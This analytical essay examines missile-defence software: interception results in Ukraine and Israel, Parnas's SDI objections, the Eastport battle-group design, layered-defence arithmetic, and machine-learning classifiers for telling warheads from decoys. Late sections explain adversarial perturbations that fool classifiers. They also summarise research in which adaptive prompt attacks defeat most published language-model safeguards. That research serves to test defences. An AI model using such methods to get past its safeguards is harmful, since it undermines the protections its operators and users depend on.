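The Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), an American audit of support for Ukraine, reported that Russia had enhanced its missiles so that they could change course instead of following an ordinary ballistic path, and that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against them. In Avaz's *Američki sistemi Patriot u problemu*, Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, explained that Patriot's software calculates where the interceptor should meet the missile, and that manoeuvres make it much harder to predict where the missile will be.

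The audit gives two examples. On 28 June 2025, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles, and on 9 July it shot down or suppressed seven of 13 missiles of unspecified types. Such counts usually come from the Ukrainian Air Force, which is a party to the war, and they are too small to prove much. Even a defence that normally stopped a third of missiles would stop one or none out of seven about a quarter of the time.

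It is also unclear how much Russia had changed the Iskander, its main ballistic missile. In *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot* ("Russia has obtained Patriot's signatures"; Kupnovytska, 2026), a Ukrainian reserve officer said that engineers had reworked the newest Patriot interceptor to deal with the Iskander's manoeuvres, and that they were modifying Patriot almost in real time while Russia kept making its own changes. Other experts Kupnovytska interviewed thought most of the features in question belonged to the original Iskander. If they are right, the threat model could have included those features before the war.

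A year later the results were much worse. According to its air force, Ukraine intercepted none of 23 Iskanders and none of six high-speed Zircon and Oniks missiles on the night of 5 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis of the air force's figures, puts the earlier interception rate in large attacks at roughly a third. At that rate, Ukraine would miss all 23 by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such attacks, so something had changed.

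The most likely explanation is a shortage of interceptors. Bloomberg found that interception rates rose around the times President Zelensky announced new deliveries, and noted that Russia had been firing more Iskanders at once. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2026) also reports significant shortages that spring of munitions for intercepting ballistic missiles. If outdated software were the main problem, new deliveries of the same interceptors should not have helped so much.

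Ukraine has done much better against slower weapons. In the four large drone attacks listed in the 2025 audit, the number of drones that got past the defences was 67 of 355 on 25 May, 87 of 472 on 31 May, one of 447 on 28 June and 17 of 728 on 9 July. Four selected nights are too few to establish a trend, and the audit gives no cause for the improvement. Russia also tried new tactics in July, sending drones and missiles at different heights and having them surround Kyiv before turning inwards, but according to press reports not many more got through.

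Ukraine has also tried to destroy the launchers before they fire. *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence has identified a longer-range Iskander, which will make the launchers harder to hunt. A missile that flies further usually arrives faster, as the Al-Hussein did, so the longer range may also affect Patriot's calculations.

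### Iran's attacks on Israel

Iran attacked Israel at longer intervals. In April 2024 it launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and the Israeli military claimed that Israel and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. The drones took hours to arrive. In October Iran used no drones and fired about 180 ballistic missiles, which arrived in minutes. The Israeli military said it had intercepted most of these but admitted that some had hit air bases. Over 12 days in June 2025 Iran fired around 550 more ballistic missiles, and the Israeli defence ministry claimed to have stopped 86 per cent of them.

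These figures all come from a party to the war. They also don't measure the same thing, because the 99 per cent includes slow drones and Israel lets missiles fall where it expects them to do no harm. They cannot show whether Iran's methods or Israel's software improved faster.

Iran made at least one change in 2025 that better software could not counter late in the missile's flight. The Israeli military reported a missile whose warhead opened at a height of about 7 km and scattered some 20 small bombs. After that, there was no longer a single object to intercept. Sessler and colleagues had given a similar warning about bomblets in 2000. A defence has to hit such a missile before the warhead opens, which requires a different interceptor or an earlier shot.

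Supply became a problem again in 2026, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimates that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell by at least 65 per cent from its pre-war level, although the Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal. The manufacturer delivered just over 600 of the most advanced type in 2025 and hopes to make 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. Exhausting the defence's interceptors is therefore a countermeasure that takes years to correct, even when the defence recognises it immediately.

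### How fast a correction has to be

A simple model can compare these wars with the one that worried Parnas. Suppose the attacker changes method every A days, and a correction takes D days from the first use of the new method until the crews have installed it. Attacks come at a steady rate, and each correction works until the next change. In every period of A days, the defence then spends the first D days with outdated software:

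> share of attacks that meet outdated software ≈ D/A, up to a maximum of 1

The 15 days in the table is how long the 1991 correction took to reach Dhahran after the Israeli data arrived. The five days excludes the time spent transporting it, which a modern army could avoid by sending the file over a network.

| Attacker changes method every | Correction takes 15 days | Correction takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
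| 180 days | 8% | 3% |
| 90 days | 17% | 6% |
| 30 days | 50% | 17% |
| 15 days | 100% | 33% |
| 5 days | 100% | 100% |

In a long war, faster corrections are worth paying for. If the attacker needs three months to develop each new method, software corrected even at the 1991 pace would be up to date for five attacks out of six. Corrections also accumulate, so the attacker may eventually run out of easy changes. But if each correction takes longer than the attacker's next change, the engineers are always working on a method that the attacker has already replaced.

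Some of the model's assumptions favour the defence. It counts the 15 days from the new method's first appearance, whereas the 15 days at Dhahran began only when somebody sent in measurements. Iraq had started firing missiles on 18 January, 39 days before the correction arrived. The model also assumes a steady rate of attack, but an attacker would do better to use a new method heavily before the correction arrives. If the attacker changes method every 90 days, and fires 20 missiles a day for the 15 days before the correction and two a day for the other 75, the defence faces 300 of the 450 missiles with outdated software. That is 67 per cent, compared with 17 per cent at a steady rate.

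In other ways the model underestimates the defense. Outdated software may still stop some missiles, as Patriot did in Ukraine. The attacker also has to spend time and money on new methods, and some of them don't work.

For a single nuclear attack, D/A is no longer a useful fraction. Parnas estimates that the battle lasts 30 to 90 minutes, and five days is 80 times as long as 90 minutes. The attacker needs only one method that the software cannot handle, because the defenders will face every warhead with the uncorrected program. To use corrected software against half the warheads in a 90-minute attack, the defenders would have to notice the problem, find the cause, change the program and install the change within 45 minutes. They would also have to skip most of the testing, so the new version might be worse than the old one.

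Some corrections are much quicker than writing new software. The crew at Dhahran needed only to restart the computer. Operators can also change a setting, such as the firing threshold, and engineers can prepare several settings in advance. Such corrections could help in a nuclear attack if somebody recognised the problem in time, but recognising it may be the slowest step. When the software mistakes disguised warheads for decoys, the screen shows a smaller attack than the real one, and the first clear sign of the mistake may be a nuclear explosion. A program that retrained itself during the battle would have the same delay, because retraining would require knowing which objects had been warheads.

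The attack might also come in waves, hours or days apart. A correction could then help against the later waves if the radars, communication links and programmers survived the first. Attackers can target all of these, and in a large nuclear war they probably would.

### Whether small wars prepare a defence for a large one

Supporters of missile defence can answer that smaller wars test the software against real enemy missiles, with real crews and mistakes, so engineers can correct it years before a large attack. Patriot is the best example. Its failures in 1991 led the Army to re-examine its algorithms and to test whether running the system for long periods caused other problems, and two major upgrades followed. The interceptor that Ukraine uses against Iskanders collides with its target instead of exploding nearby.

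Combat also produces evidence that testing cannot. Sullivan and colleagues point out that the record of 44 engagements in the Gulf War, despite its gaps, is larger and more realistic than anything a test range could have produced. Programmers can use such records to check how accurately a simulator models an enemy missile. Correcting the software repeatedly also gives the armed services practice, which should shorten D in the next war.

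Defending against a large nuclear attack involves some of the same basic tasks as a small war, such as passing data between radars, keeping the clocks right and assigning interceptors, and a small war is likely to reveal faults in them. It is a poorer test of telling warheads from decoys in space. An Iskander has a range of about 500 km, while an intercontinental missile can release dozens of balloons that coast with the warhead for 20 minutes. Iran's missiles are a closer match, since they rise above the atmosphere and Israel tries to hit some of them there. But 550 missiles over 12 days is a much lighter load than thousands of warheads and many more decoys in half an hour.

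The number of engagements matters less if the enemy in the large war is holding back some of its countermeasures. Russia can fire hundreds of Iskanders at Ukraine without revealing how its intercontinental missiles would disguise their warheads, and it has good reason to keep this secret in a war against a country without nuclear weapons. Each successful correction might then make the defenders more confident even though they had learned nothing about the decoys they would face.

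Attackers learn from small wars too. Russia has watched Patriot operate for more than three years and can compare what it fired with what got through. Ukraine's allies can use the same battles to improve their defences, so the experience does not obviously favour either side. North Korean engineers may also be learning how their missiles fare against an American defence, since Avaz lists the KN-23, alongside the Iskander, among the ballistic missiles that threaten Ukraine most.

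## Designs that rely on fewer assumptions

A nuclear attack leaves no time to correct the software, so the defenders would have to fight with the program they already had. Engineers can try to make that program depend less on knowing the attack in advance, for instance by letting parts of the defence operate independently when their links fail, or by adding layers in case the enemy defeats one. The Eastport Study Group proposed a design along these lines in 1985, six months after Parnas resigned.

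### What the designers cannot size

Parnas thought that nobody could predict the targets, the communication links, which parts of the system would survive, or the computing load. The load matters because the software has strict deadlines. Programmers can write a timetable that guarantees these deadlines only if they know the heaviest load the software will face.

Suppose that updating one track takes a thousandth of a second and that the program must update every track every two seconds. It can follow 2,000 objects. If 4,000 arrive and the program works through the list in order, it updates each one only every four seconds. In that time, an object accelerating at 10 metres per second squared moves 80 metres from its predicted position, instead of 20. A radar that searches only within 50 metres of that position will lose it. The program must take extra time to find it again, which delays the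 other updates. Doubling the load could therefore cause the defence to lose far more than half of its tracks.

The program could meet its deadlines by tracking 2,000 objects and ignoring the rest. But somebody has to write the rule for choosing which objects to ignore, and a good rule would have to distinguish warheads from decoys.

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that nobody could estimate the computing needs of an SDI system to better than a factor of ten, but expected processors to become fast enough within about ten years. Processors have since improved by much more than a factor of ten, so this part of Parnas's objection is now much weaker. But a faster processor does not give a radar more time to look at each object or an interceptor more time to reach it.

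Parnas also expected the sensors and weapons to keep changing, even after deployment. Most would have large programs of their own, which separate teams could modify independently, and the battle-management software would have to work with all of them. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how changing requirements affected a much smaller project, the combat software for the Navy's DD 963 destroyers. A year into development, the buyers added active electronic warfare to the requirements, and a year later they removed it. On the first ship's maiden voyage, its commander reported that software deficiencies kept it from performing its function. The office considered the changes a prime reason, though they were probably not the only one.

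### When software survives the loss of its parts

Engineers call software "fail-soft" if it keeps working, perhaps less well, after some of its parts fail. The telephone network, which the Office of Technology Assessment compared with a missile defence, meets Parnas's four conditions for fail-soft software fairly well.

| Condition | Telephone network | Missile defence under attack |
|---|---|---|
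| Past experience shows which failures are likely | Engineers have about a century of experience | There has been no earlier battle of this kind |
| Failures are rare and independent | Most faults have local causes | The enemy tries to cause many failures at once |
| The system has spare capacity | Other exchanges can take the calls | The enemy can send enough objects to use it up |
| A missed deadline does no lasting harm | The caller can dial again | The warhead may reach its target |

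The enemy can undermine all four conditions. Suppose a defence has ten computers and needs any eight of them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the battle, independently of the others, three or more will fail only about once in 9,000 battles. But that estimate no longer holds if the enemy can destroy three.

Safeguard illustrates the first condition. Its designers built in ways to detect and handle faults, but tests of the prototype showed that they had prepared for the wrong ones. Because the design already included a mechanism for handling faults, programmers needed only a few weeks to change which faults it covered, altering perhaps 10 per cent of the operational code, but they would not have had those weeks in a war.

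Mechanisms that protect against failures can also cause them. The space shuttle had four computers that ran the same flight program and voted on critical calculations, plus a fifth that ran a different program as a backup. Shortly before one of the early launches, the backup program could not synchronise with the other four computers, and NASA had to postpone the flight by a day.

### Battle groups that can fight alone

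The Fletcher Report, a Pentagon study of 1983, had described an idealised defence in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need. Its writers warned that this was not a design manual, but the contractors whose plans the Eastport Study Group reviewed had followed it closely. The panel thought their plans demanded excessively sophisticated software that nobody could adequately test. It compared its own alternative to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. The defence would work roughly like this:

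1. Satellites that are near each other form a battle group. Its membership changes as they move along their orbits or stop working.
2. The sensors in a group combine their measurements of the same missiles, perhaps every hundredth of a second, to track them more accurately than one sensor could.
3. Each weapon platform can choose its own targets from local data. It uses information from other platforms if it arrives, but does not depend on it.
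4. The group sends a short summary of the local battle up the chain of command, perhaps once a second.
5. Higher levels combine the summaries to assess the whole attack. During the slower midcourse phase, they also decide which targets matter most, so that too many warheads do not reach the same area.

People would still have to authorise the use of weapons, and could arm only some of the groups.

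The panel noticed that coordination over longer distances can usually take longer, because missiles move much more slowly than radio signals. A platform has no immediate use for details of a battle beyond the range of its weapons. A defence also does not need records as consistent as a bank's, which are wrong if the bank's computers lose even one small transaction. If a nearby nuclear explosion makes a platform lose its list of targets, it can build a new one from fresh sensor data while the other platforms keep fighting.

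This design is a good answer to much of what Parnas wrote about unpredictable links, because a group that loses contact with headquarters can still fight if it already has permission to fire. To handle changing sensors and weapons, the panel recommended an "open system", with standard messages that any new component could send and receive. It acknowledged that designing such systems was still very much a research topic.

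### How much coordination is worth

The Eastport Study Group estimated that tight coordination would improve the defence's performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases. During the boost phase, platforms that chose their targets independently would need about 20 per cent more shots to destroy the same number of missiles, because some would shoot at the same missile. The panel cited a preliminary analysis and simulations, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted three years later that nobody had made the analysis or its assumptions available.

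A simple model gives some idea of when the figure is plausible. Suppose every shot hits, each platform picks its targets at random, and nobody sees the results before all the shots have been fired. If the defence fires S shots at M missiles, and both numbers are large, the share it destroys is

> f = 1 − e^(−S/M)

It therefore needs −M ln(1 − f) shots to destroy a share f, whereas perfectly coordinated platforms would need only fM.

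| Share of missiles destroyed | Extra shots needed without coordination |
|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 156% |
| 95% | 215% |

In this model, an estimate of 20 per cent is about right for a defence that destroys a third of the missiles, but much too low for one that destroys nearly all of them. Platforms could do better than in the model by shooting at the nearest missile, or by checking for hits before shooting again. They could do worse if they all run the same program and it gives priority to the brightest plume, because several may then choose the same missile. The enemy could exploit this with one unusually bright rocket.

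The panel was willing to accept some wasted shots. Software would make up no more than a few per cent of the total cost by every estimate the panel had seen, so designers would be tempted to save money on satellites by writing cleverer programs. The panel warned that the country might then get a cheaper system that did not work.

Giving up coordination also makes each group's software do more, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. If the groups do not share their tracks, each has to follow more objects itself and may have to do its own discrimination. Sharing only a little information would not simplify the software much, because reliable procedures for exchanging small amounts of data are nearly as hard to build as those for large amounts.

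The 20 per cent figure does not apply to the whole battle, either. In midcourse, the Eastport panel still wanted higher levels to set priorities among the warheads, because this could substantially reduce the number that got through. The panel admitted that this coordination would be difficult to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. Midcourse also has the most decoys, which makes it the hardest phase in which to identify warheads, and it is the phase in which the design simplifies the software least.

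### From tested groups to the whole defence

The main attraction of independent groups is that engineers can test them one at a time. The Eastport Study Group hoped that engineers could then add up the results, as they do for offensive missiles. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of the missiles in a large attack to reach their targets, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

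If 1,000 missiles each have an 80% chance of arriving and fail independently, about 800 will arrive, and the number will nearly always be between 775 and 825. If their only flaw is a shared one that makes them all fail in certain weather, and that weather occurs one day in five, the average is still 800, but none arrive on a bad day. Engineers who test one missile at a time, on different days, may get 16 successes out of 20 in either case.

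Even with perfectly reliable equipment, how well the defence works depends on how many missiles the enemy makes each battle group face, whereas the chance that an offensive missile works does not usually depend on how many others its owner launches. The panel assumed that each weapon platform in orbit could reach about 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface, so if every missile came from one place, only about 2.5 per cent of the platforms could shoot at them during the boost phase. That is ten platforms in a defence with 400, one of the numbers the panel considered. Even if the launch sites covered an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km, only about 40 could take part. A test against five missiles would not show how those platforms would handle 500.

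The panel's design makes the load easier to test, because simulating such a concentrated attack on one group is a much smaller task than simulating the entire war. The design helps less if all the groups share a false assumption. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that replacing failed software with a copy of itself produces the same failure under the same conditions. If 100 groups use the same rule to recognise missiles and one group cannot recognise a rocket, the others cannot recognise it either.

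So it is reasonable to infer from one group to the whole when failures have local causes, such as a broken sensor, but not for what engineers call common-cause failures, which have a shared cause. An enemy will look for such shared causes. The panel did not fully examine this possibility, and it listed how far to consider attacks on the defence itself among the questions beyond its expertise.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, critics of the SDI also argued that a group able to fight alone would need a very complex program, because it would have to do nearly everything itself. They added that no software design method had ever produced a weapon system that worked correctly the first time it was used in battle.

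Parnas agreed with the panel that errors would remain in the software. The panel concluded that the system should tolerate them. Parnas had already argued against this idea in his 1985 essays, because he did not think failures in a battle would be independent. In a letter published in 1987, he called error statistics an excellent diversion and wrote that a low error rate would not make the defence effective. To him, the important questions were whether the software would work acceptably when first used, and whether anyone could be confident before then of having found the last serious error.

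### Three layers and one countermeasure

Defences usually have several layers so that later ones can stop what earlier ones miss. The Eastport panel assumed at least one layer for each phase of flight. If three layers each let through 20 per cent of the warheads that reach them, and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

> 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Three rather ordinary layers of defense let through only eight of 1,000 warheads. This is a very good result, but it depends on multiplying together the fractions of warheads that each layer lets through.

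Suppose one countermeasure weakens the boost and midcourse layers so that each lets through 80 per cent. Then 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 128 get through, 16 times as many as before, even though the terminal layer works as well as it did.

The plans of the 1980s made such a countermeasure plausible. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the boost and midcourse layers would have tracked their targets mainly with infrared satellites, while the terminal layer would have used aircraft and ground radars. The boost and midcourse layers could also have shared the same orbiting weapons. An enemy who destroyed enough satellites would therefore have weakened two layers at once. The office thought nuclear-armed missiles launched from the ground against satellites would be a significant threat. SDI officials replied that adequate protective measures could meet it.

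A failure can also spread between layers that share no equipment. In the original example, the midcourse layer expects 200 warheads and the terminal layer expects 40. Suppose each layer has enough interceptors to engage twice as many warheads as it expects, using one interceptor per warhead. The enemy then introduces fast-burning rockets, and the boost layer lets 800 warheads through. The midcourse layer can engage only 400 and destroys 320, which leaves 480. The terminal layer engages 80 and destroys 64, so 416 warheads get through.

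| What happens to the defence | Warheads that get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Every layer lets through 20% | 8 |
| The boost layer lets through 80%, and later layers have plenty of interceptors | 32 |
| Two layers let through 80%, and all have plenty of interceptors | 128 |
| The boost layer lets through 80%, and later layers can engage twice what they expect | 416 |

Testing each layer separately would not reveal this dependence. Suppose each layer lets through 12 per cent of the warheads that reach it nine times out of ten, but one time in ten something disrupts all the layers and each lets through 92 per cent. The average for each layer is still 20 per cent (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 92), so separate tests would confirm the original figures. But the average number of warheads that get through all three layers is about 79 rather than eight. When the layers are disrupted, about 779 get through,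 and an enemy who knows what causes the disruption can make sure that the attack coincides with it.

Engineers can justify multiplying the layers' probabilities of ordinary breakdown by showing that the layers share no power supply, data link or program, and that each has enough capacity if the one before it fails. Against an enemy, they must also show that no single countermeasure weakens two layers, including countermeasures they do not know about. They can still rule out particular shared weaknesses. For example, if the midcourse layer has its own ground radars and can work with those alone, destroying the satellites no longer defeats it.

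### What diversity restores

The Eastport panel recognised that independence was not enough. It noted that the United States relies on several kinds of nuclear forces, so a Soviet countermeasure against one would leave the others intact. It wanted a defence to have the same variety, with different companies supplying different equipment and software to the battle groups so that the groups would be unlikely to share the same errors.

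In the example with 128 warheads, suppose that each weakened layer uses two types of sensor, each responsible for half the warheads, and that the countermeasure works against only one type. The half of the layer that relies on that type lets through 80 per cent of its warheads and the other half still lets through 20 per cent, so the layer as a whole lets through 50 per cent. The number of warheads that get past all three layers is then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50. This is less than half of 128, but still about six times the original eight. If the enemy also finds a countermeasure to the other type of sensor, the number returns to 128.

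Diversity is more useful when the parts depend on different physical properties, as infrared telescopes and radars do, than when they only have different programmers. Two teams that write separate programs from the same threat model will share its false assumptions, even if they share no other mistakes. The panel recommended research on whether programmers tend to make similar errors, since this would be an argument against relying on several versions of a program. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students separately wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

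Using different types of sensors also helps reveal errors. The panel suggested attaching a margin of error to important figures. If several sensors report about 600 launches and differ by only four, a commander can be quite confident in the number. If they differ by 400, at least some are wrong. So if a disguise makes an attack look small to one type of sensor, a disagreement with another type might reveal it.

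When sensors disagree, someone has to decide which to believe. The Office of Technology Assessment considered letting a human operator switch the software to a backup set of rules if the enemy had badly deceived it. This could save the battle if the operator quickly recognised the cause and the remedy. But few existing systems allow it, because people rarely understand the situation in time and changing rules mid-calculation is difficult. The operator might also switch away from rules that were working.

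Variety also worsens the sixth item on Parnas's list. Two types of sensor need two programs, two sets of tests and more connections to the rest of the system, and different companies may change the programs at different times. The added complexity is probably justified when it removes an important shared weakness, but adding variety everywhere could create more faults than it prevents.

### The assessment of 1988

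The Office of Technology Assessment considered the panel's design and the arguments against it. It accepted that a suitable architecture might make the software more dependable, but found no way to measure the improvement. Any estimate of dependability would have to be subjective. The office also found no good way to know whether the software would lose performance gradually under a heavier attack or fail catastrophically. Simulations could reduce the failure rate but would not answer this question, and the office did not expect foreseeable advances in software engineering to answer it either.

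The office also said the software might never pass its peacetime tests. Soviet countermeasures would keep changing the requirements, and each correction might introduce a new fault that made the next test fail. In large programs, changes eventually add errors faster than programmers can remove them, and the software has to be rewritten. Soviet countermeasures would partly determine how soon that happened.

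The Eastport Study Group and the Office of Technology Assessment gave advice that is hard to reconcile. The Eastport group wanted an open system that could evolve for decades, and proposed building several prototypes to find out what the requirements should be. The Office of Technology Assessment said that developers should settle the architecture, the technologies and a consistent set of requirements for the system's whole lifetime before starting the software. It would allow the defence to grow in stages if the final requirements were clear from the beginning. That makes sense for most software, but the final requirements for a missile defence depend on what the enemy builds in the meantime. Prototypes seem a more realistic way to begin, although they can't reveal those requirements either.

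The office was also concerned about how little the SDI programme was spending on the hardest problems. By June 1987 the programme had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management, including projects it expected to start soon. About $3 million of this was specifically for hardware and software that could keep working after a failure.

The office did describe an argument for trusting the software anyway. If the defence was meant to deter an attack, passing every peacetime test might be enough, and if deterrence succeeded, nobody would ever learn whether the software worked. Soviet planners would find its performance just as hard to predict.

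### Designing for the worst attack on a list

Engineers who cannot say which attack is most likely can list possible attacks and find the one that each design handles least well. They then choose the design whose worst result is best.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two designs cost the same and each faces 100 warheads. Planners think there is a 95 per cent chance that the enemy will use simple decoys and a 5 per cent chance that it will hide the warheads in balloons.

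| | Specialised design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stopped if the enemy uses simple decoys | 95 | 80 |
| Warheads stopped if the enemy uses balloons | 20 | 65 |
| Average at the planners' odds | 91 | 79 |
| Worst result on the list | 20 | 65 |

The balanced design stops at least 65 warheads instead of 20, as long as the attack is on the list. But it stops 15 fewer in the attack that planners expect, and 12 fewer on average under their odds. If the planners trust those odds, they should choose the specialised design, unless they care much more about avoiding the worst result than about the average. The balanced design has the better average once the chance of balloons exceeds 25 per cent. The chance could easily be higher than that, because an enemy that knows the defence is specialised will use balloons if it can build them.

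A stated list of attacks also answers part of Parnas's objection about deadlines. If no attack on the list contains more than 5,000 objects, programmers can work out a timetable for handling 5,000 and show that the software will meet it. They can then tell buyers exactly what the defence is built to handle, which is more useful than a general claim that it works.

But the method guarantees nothing about attacks that are not on the list, and a longer list does not always lead to a better design. Suppose someone adds an attack with so many warheads and decoys that no affordable defence would stop more than a few. Every design then has almost the same worst result, so the method no longer gives much reason to prefer one over another. To get a useful answer, the planners have to leave that attack out or give it less weight, which again requires them to judge what the enemy is likely to do.

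Designers can at least choose assumptions that are hard for the enemy to break. Building several hundred more intercontinental missiles takes years, and satellites would probably see some of the work. Changing the temperature of a decoy may take only a different coating, and nobody outside the factory need know. A defence that assumes a limit on the number of missiles can still fail if the enemy builds more, but its owners are more likely to find out in time to change the design.

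## Machine learning in place of written rules

Engineers could also use machine learning instead of writing rules for recognising warheads. In machine learning, a program adjusts its own numbers until it gives the right answer for most of a large set of examples. Nobody has to describe a warhead in words, but an incomplete specification may still be a problem.

### Parnas's essay on artificial intelligence

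In his fifth essay of 1985, Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first was any use of computers to solve problems that had previously required human intelligence. The second was a particular technique, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program based on the answers. He had seen outstanding work of the first kind, but no common method in it that would apply to missile defence. One of his examples was a speech recogniser based on probability theory instead of experts' rules. Today's trained classifiers resemble that recogniser much more than the technique he attacked.

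He called the rule-of-thumb technique dangerous. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and programmers added another rule whenever they met a case that the old ones did not handle. Nobody understood the resulting program well, and "one never knows when the program will fail." The programs he examined closely handled a few obvious cases spectacularly, but their developers had left the rest to future researchers. The one success that everybody cited, a program for configuring VAX computers, had reportedly become a nightmare to maintain.

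A program that learns from examples avoids the complaint about experts' rules but is still open to the complaint about unpredictability, perhaps more so, because a neural network may contain millions of numbers that no programmer chose. A good demonstration on well-chosen cases can also mislead buyers as easily today as it did in 1985.

Parnas also asked whether anybody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. If not, the programmers had no expert to copy. This objection is weaker against machine learning, which needs correct answers to learn from but not an expert. Programs for the board game Go became better than any human largely by playing against themselves, which worked because the rules always determine who won. In an American flight test, the engineers know which object is the warhead because they put it there. Analysts watching a foreign test can sometimes work out which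 objects were heavy when the objects re-enter the atmosphere, but only for those the other country chose to fly.

### Training data as a threat model

Each training example consists of some sensor measurements and the correct label, such as "warhead" or "decoy". The program calculates a score from the measurements, compares the result with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The engineers then test it on examples they kept out of training. A good result shows that the program can handle new objects from the same source as the training examples, but it is little evidence that the program can handle objects from other sources.

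The homeland defence has attempted about 20 interceptions since 1999, so most training examples of warheads in space probably have to come from simulators. The simulator's programmers decide how warm the warheads are and how the decoys tumble. These decisions, once recorded in a written threat model, are now part of the training data.

Researchers who work on radar recognition are short of data even for ordinary vehicles. In 2025 Liu, Li and colleagues released *ATRNet-STAR*, a collection of more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle, and used it to compare 15 recognition methods in seven experimental settings. They noted that the only earlier public collection of this kind dated from the 1990s. The team could image real vehicles in different places and from different angles, but missile-defense developers cannot obtain Russian warheads and release them in space to collect similar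 data.

Training on simulated examples can work well when the simulation is good. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers on computer-generated radar images of ten types of vehicle and tested them on real images. Ordinary training methods had serious difficulty because the two sets of images differed. After the researchers changed the training method, varied the images and combined several networks, the classifiers identified more than 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly. But the simulated images came from detailed models of the same vehicles that appeared in the test. American engineers can build such a model of their own target missile, but not of a decoy they have never seen.

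Assumptions are also easier to overlook in data than in a document. If a threat model states that enemy rockets burn for at least three minutes, an intelligence analyst can object. In a training set of 50,000 simulated launches, the shortest burn might happen to be 181 seconds, though nobody chose a minimum. An engineer who thinks to sort the launches by burn time will find this quickly, but a pattern in something nobody recorded is harder to find. For example, if every test warhead flew in sunlight, the program might learn to recognise sunlit objects, and the held-out examples would not reveal the mistake because those warheads were sunlit too.

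Buyers can ask for the data as well as the program. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, required bidders on *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for AI software, to document their training and test data and how they had generated it. Reviewers could then question the data as they would a threat model.

### When the attack is not in the data

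The earlier example of discrimination scores, with decoys averaging 0 and warheads averaging 3, can show what a trained classifier does with something new. Suppose it learned from equal numbers of each. For an object with score x, the best estimate of the probability that it is a warhead is

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − 3x))

An object that scores 1.5 gets a probability of one half, and one that scores 2 gets 82 per cent.

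Changed conditions can make these probabilities wrong even if every object looks as it did in training. Suppose the enemy sends 99 decoys for every warhead. Only about 4 per cent of objects that score 2 are now warheads, but the program still reports 82 per cent. Engineers can correct this with simple arithmetic if they know the new proportions. Other changes, such as colder objects or a different angle of sunlight, may also have a known correction. In a missile attack, however, the enemy chooses the number of decoys, and the defenders need the classifier to count them.

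An unknown class of object is harder to handle. Suppose the enemy covers its warheads with cooled shrouds unlike anything in the training data, and the shrouded warheads score −7. The formula gives a probability of less than one in 100 billion that such an object is a warhead. An operator who saw that figure would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The program has only two labels, and it assigns more extreme probabilities to objects that are further from the training data.

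An enemy who knows how the classifier works can also choose inputs that mislead it. Suppose the score is the sum of 400 measurements, each multiplied by 0.05 or −0.05, and that each measurement varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1, as before. If the enemy shifts every measurement by only 0.15 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 400 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 3, and the warheads average 0, like the decoys. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.15.

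In his first essay, Parnas wrote that engineers can trust systems described by continuous functions because small changes in the input have correspondingly small effects. Most neural networks are also continuous functions, but when they have hundreds of inputs, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the output.

Making such changes to a real object is harder than calculating them, because a coating affects many measurements at once and has to keep working as the object turns. The attacker must also know which way to shift each measurement. An attacker without the real classifier could train a similar one and hope that both make the same mistakes. This often works with image classifiers, though less reliably than attacking the original.

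More training data does not necessarily remove the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well itself. KataGo had learned from a huge number of games, and Go has a complete set of rules, so the weakness did not come from a gap in the specification. Some of the same researchers later tried three defences for Go programs, including repeated retraining against the attacks. These stopped some of the known attacks, but none held against newly trained opponents.

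*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported a similar result for language models. It examined 12 published defences against prompts that make a model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The original tests were probably an example of what Kintner called the "last move fallacy". However, all these attackers could practise against the program they wanted to defeat, which an enemy cannot do with secret missile-defence software unless it steals a copy.

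### Recognising the unfamiliar

One remedy is out-of-distribution detection, in which the program flags any object unlike anything in its training data. In the scores example, the program could flag everything below −3 or above 6. This would catch the shrouded warheads at −7 while flagging only about one ordinary decoy in 740.

It would not help against warheads disguised to average 0.5, as in the earlier threshold example. The program would flag about one in 4,300 of these, a lower rate than for ordinary decoys. A detector of this kind flags unusual objects, and a good disguise makes a warhead look ordinary.

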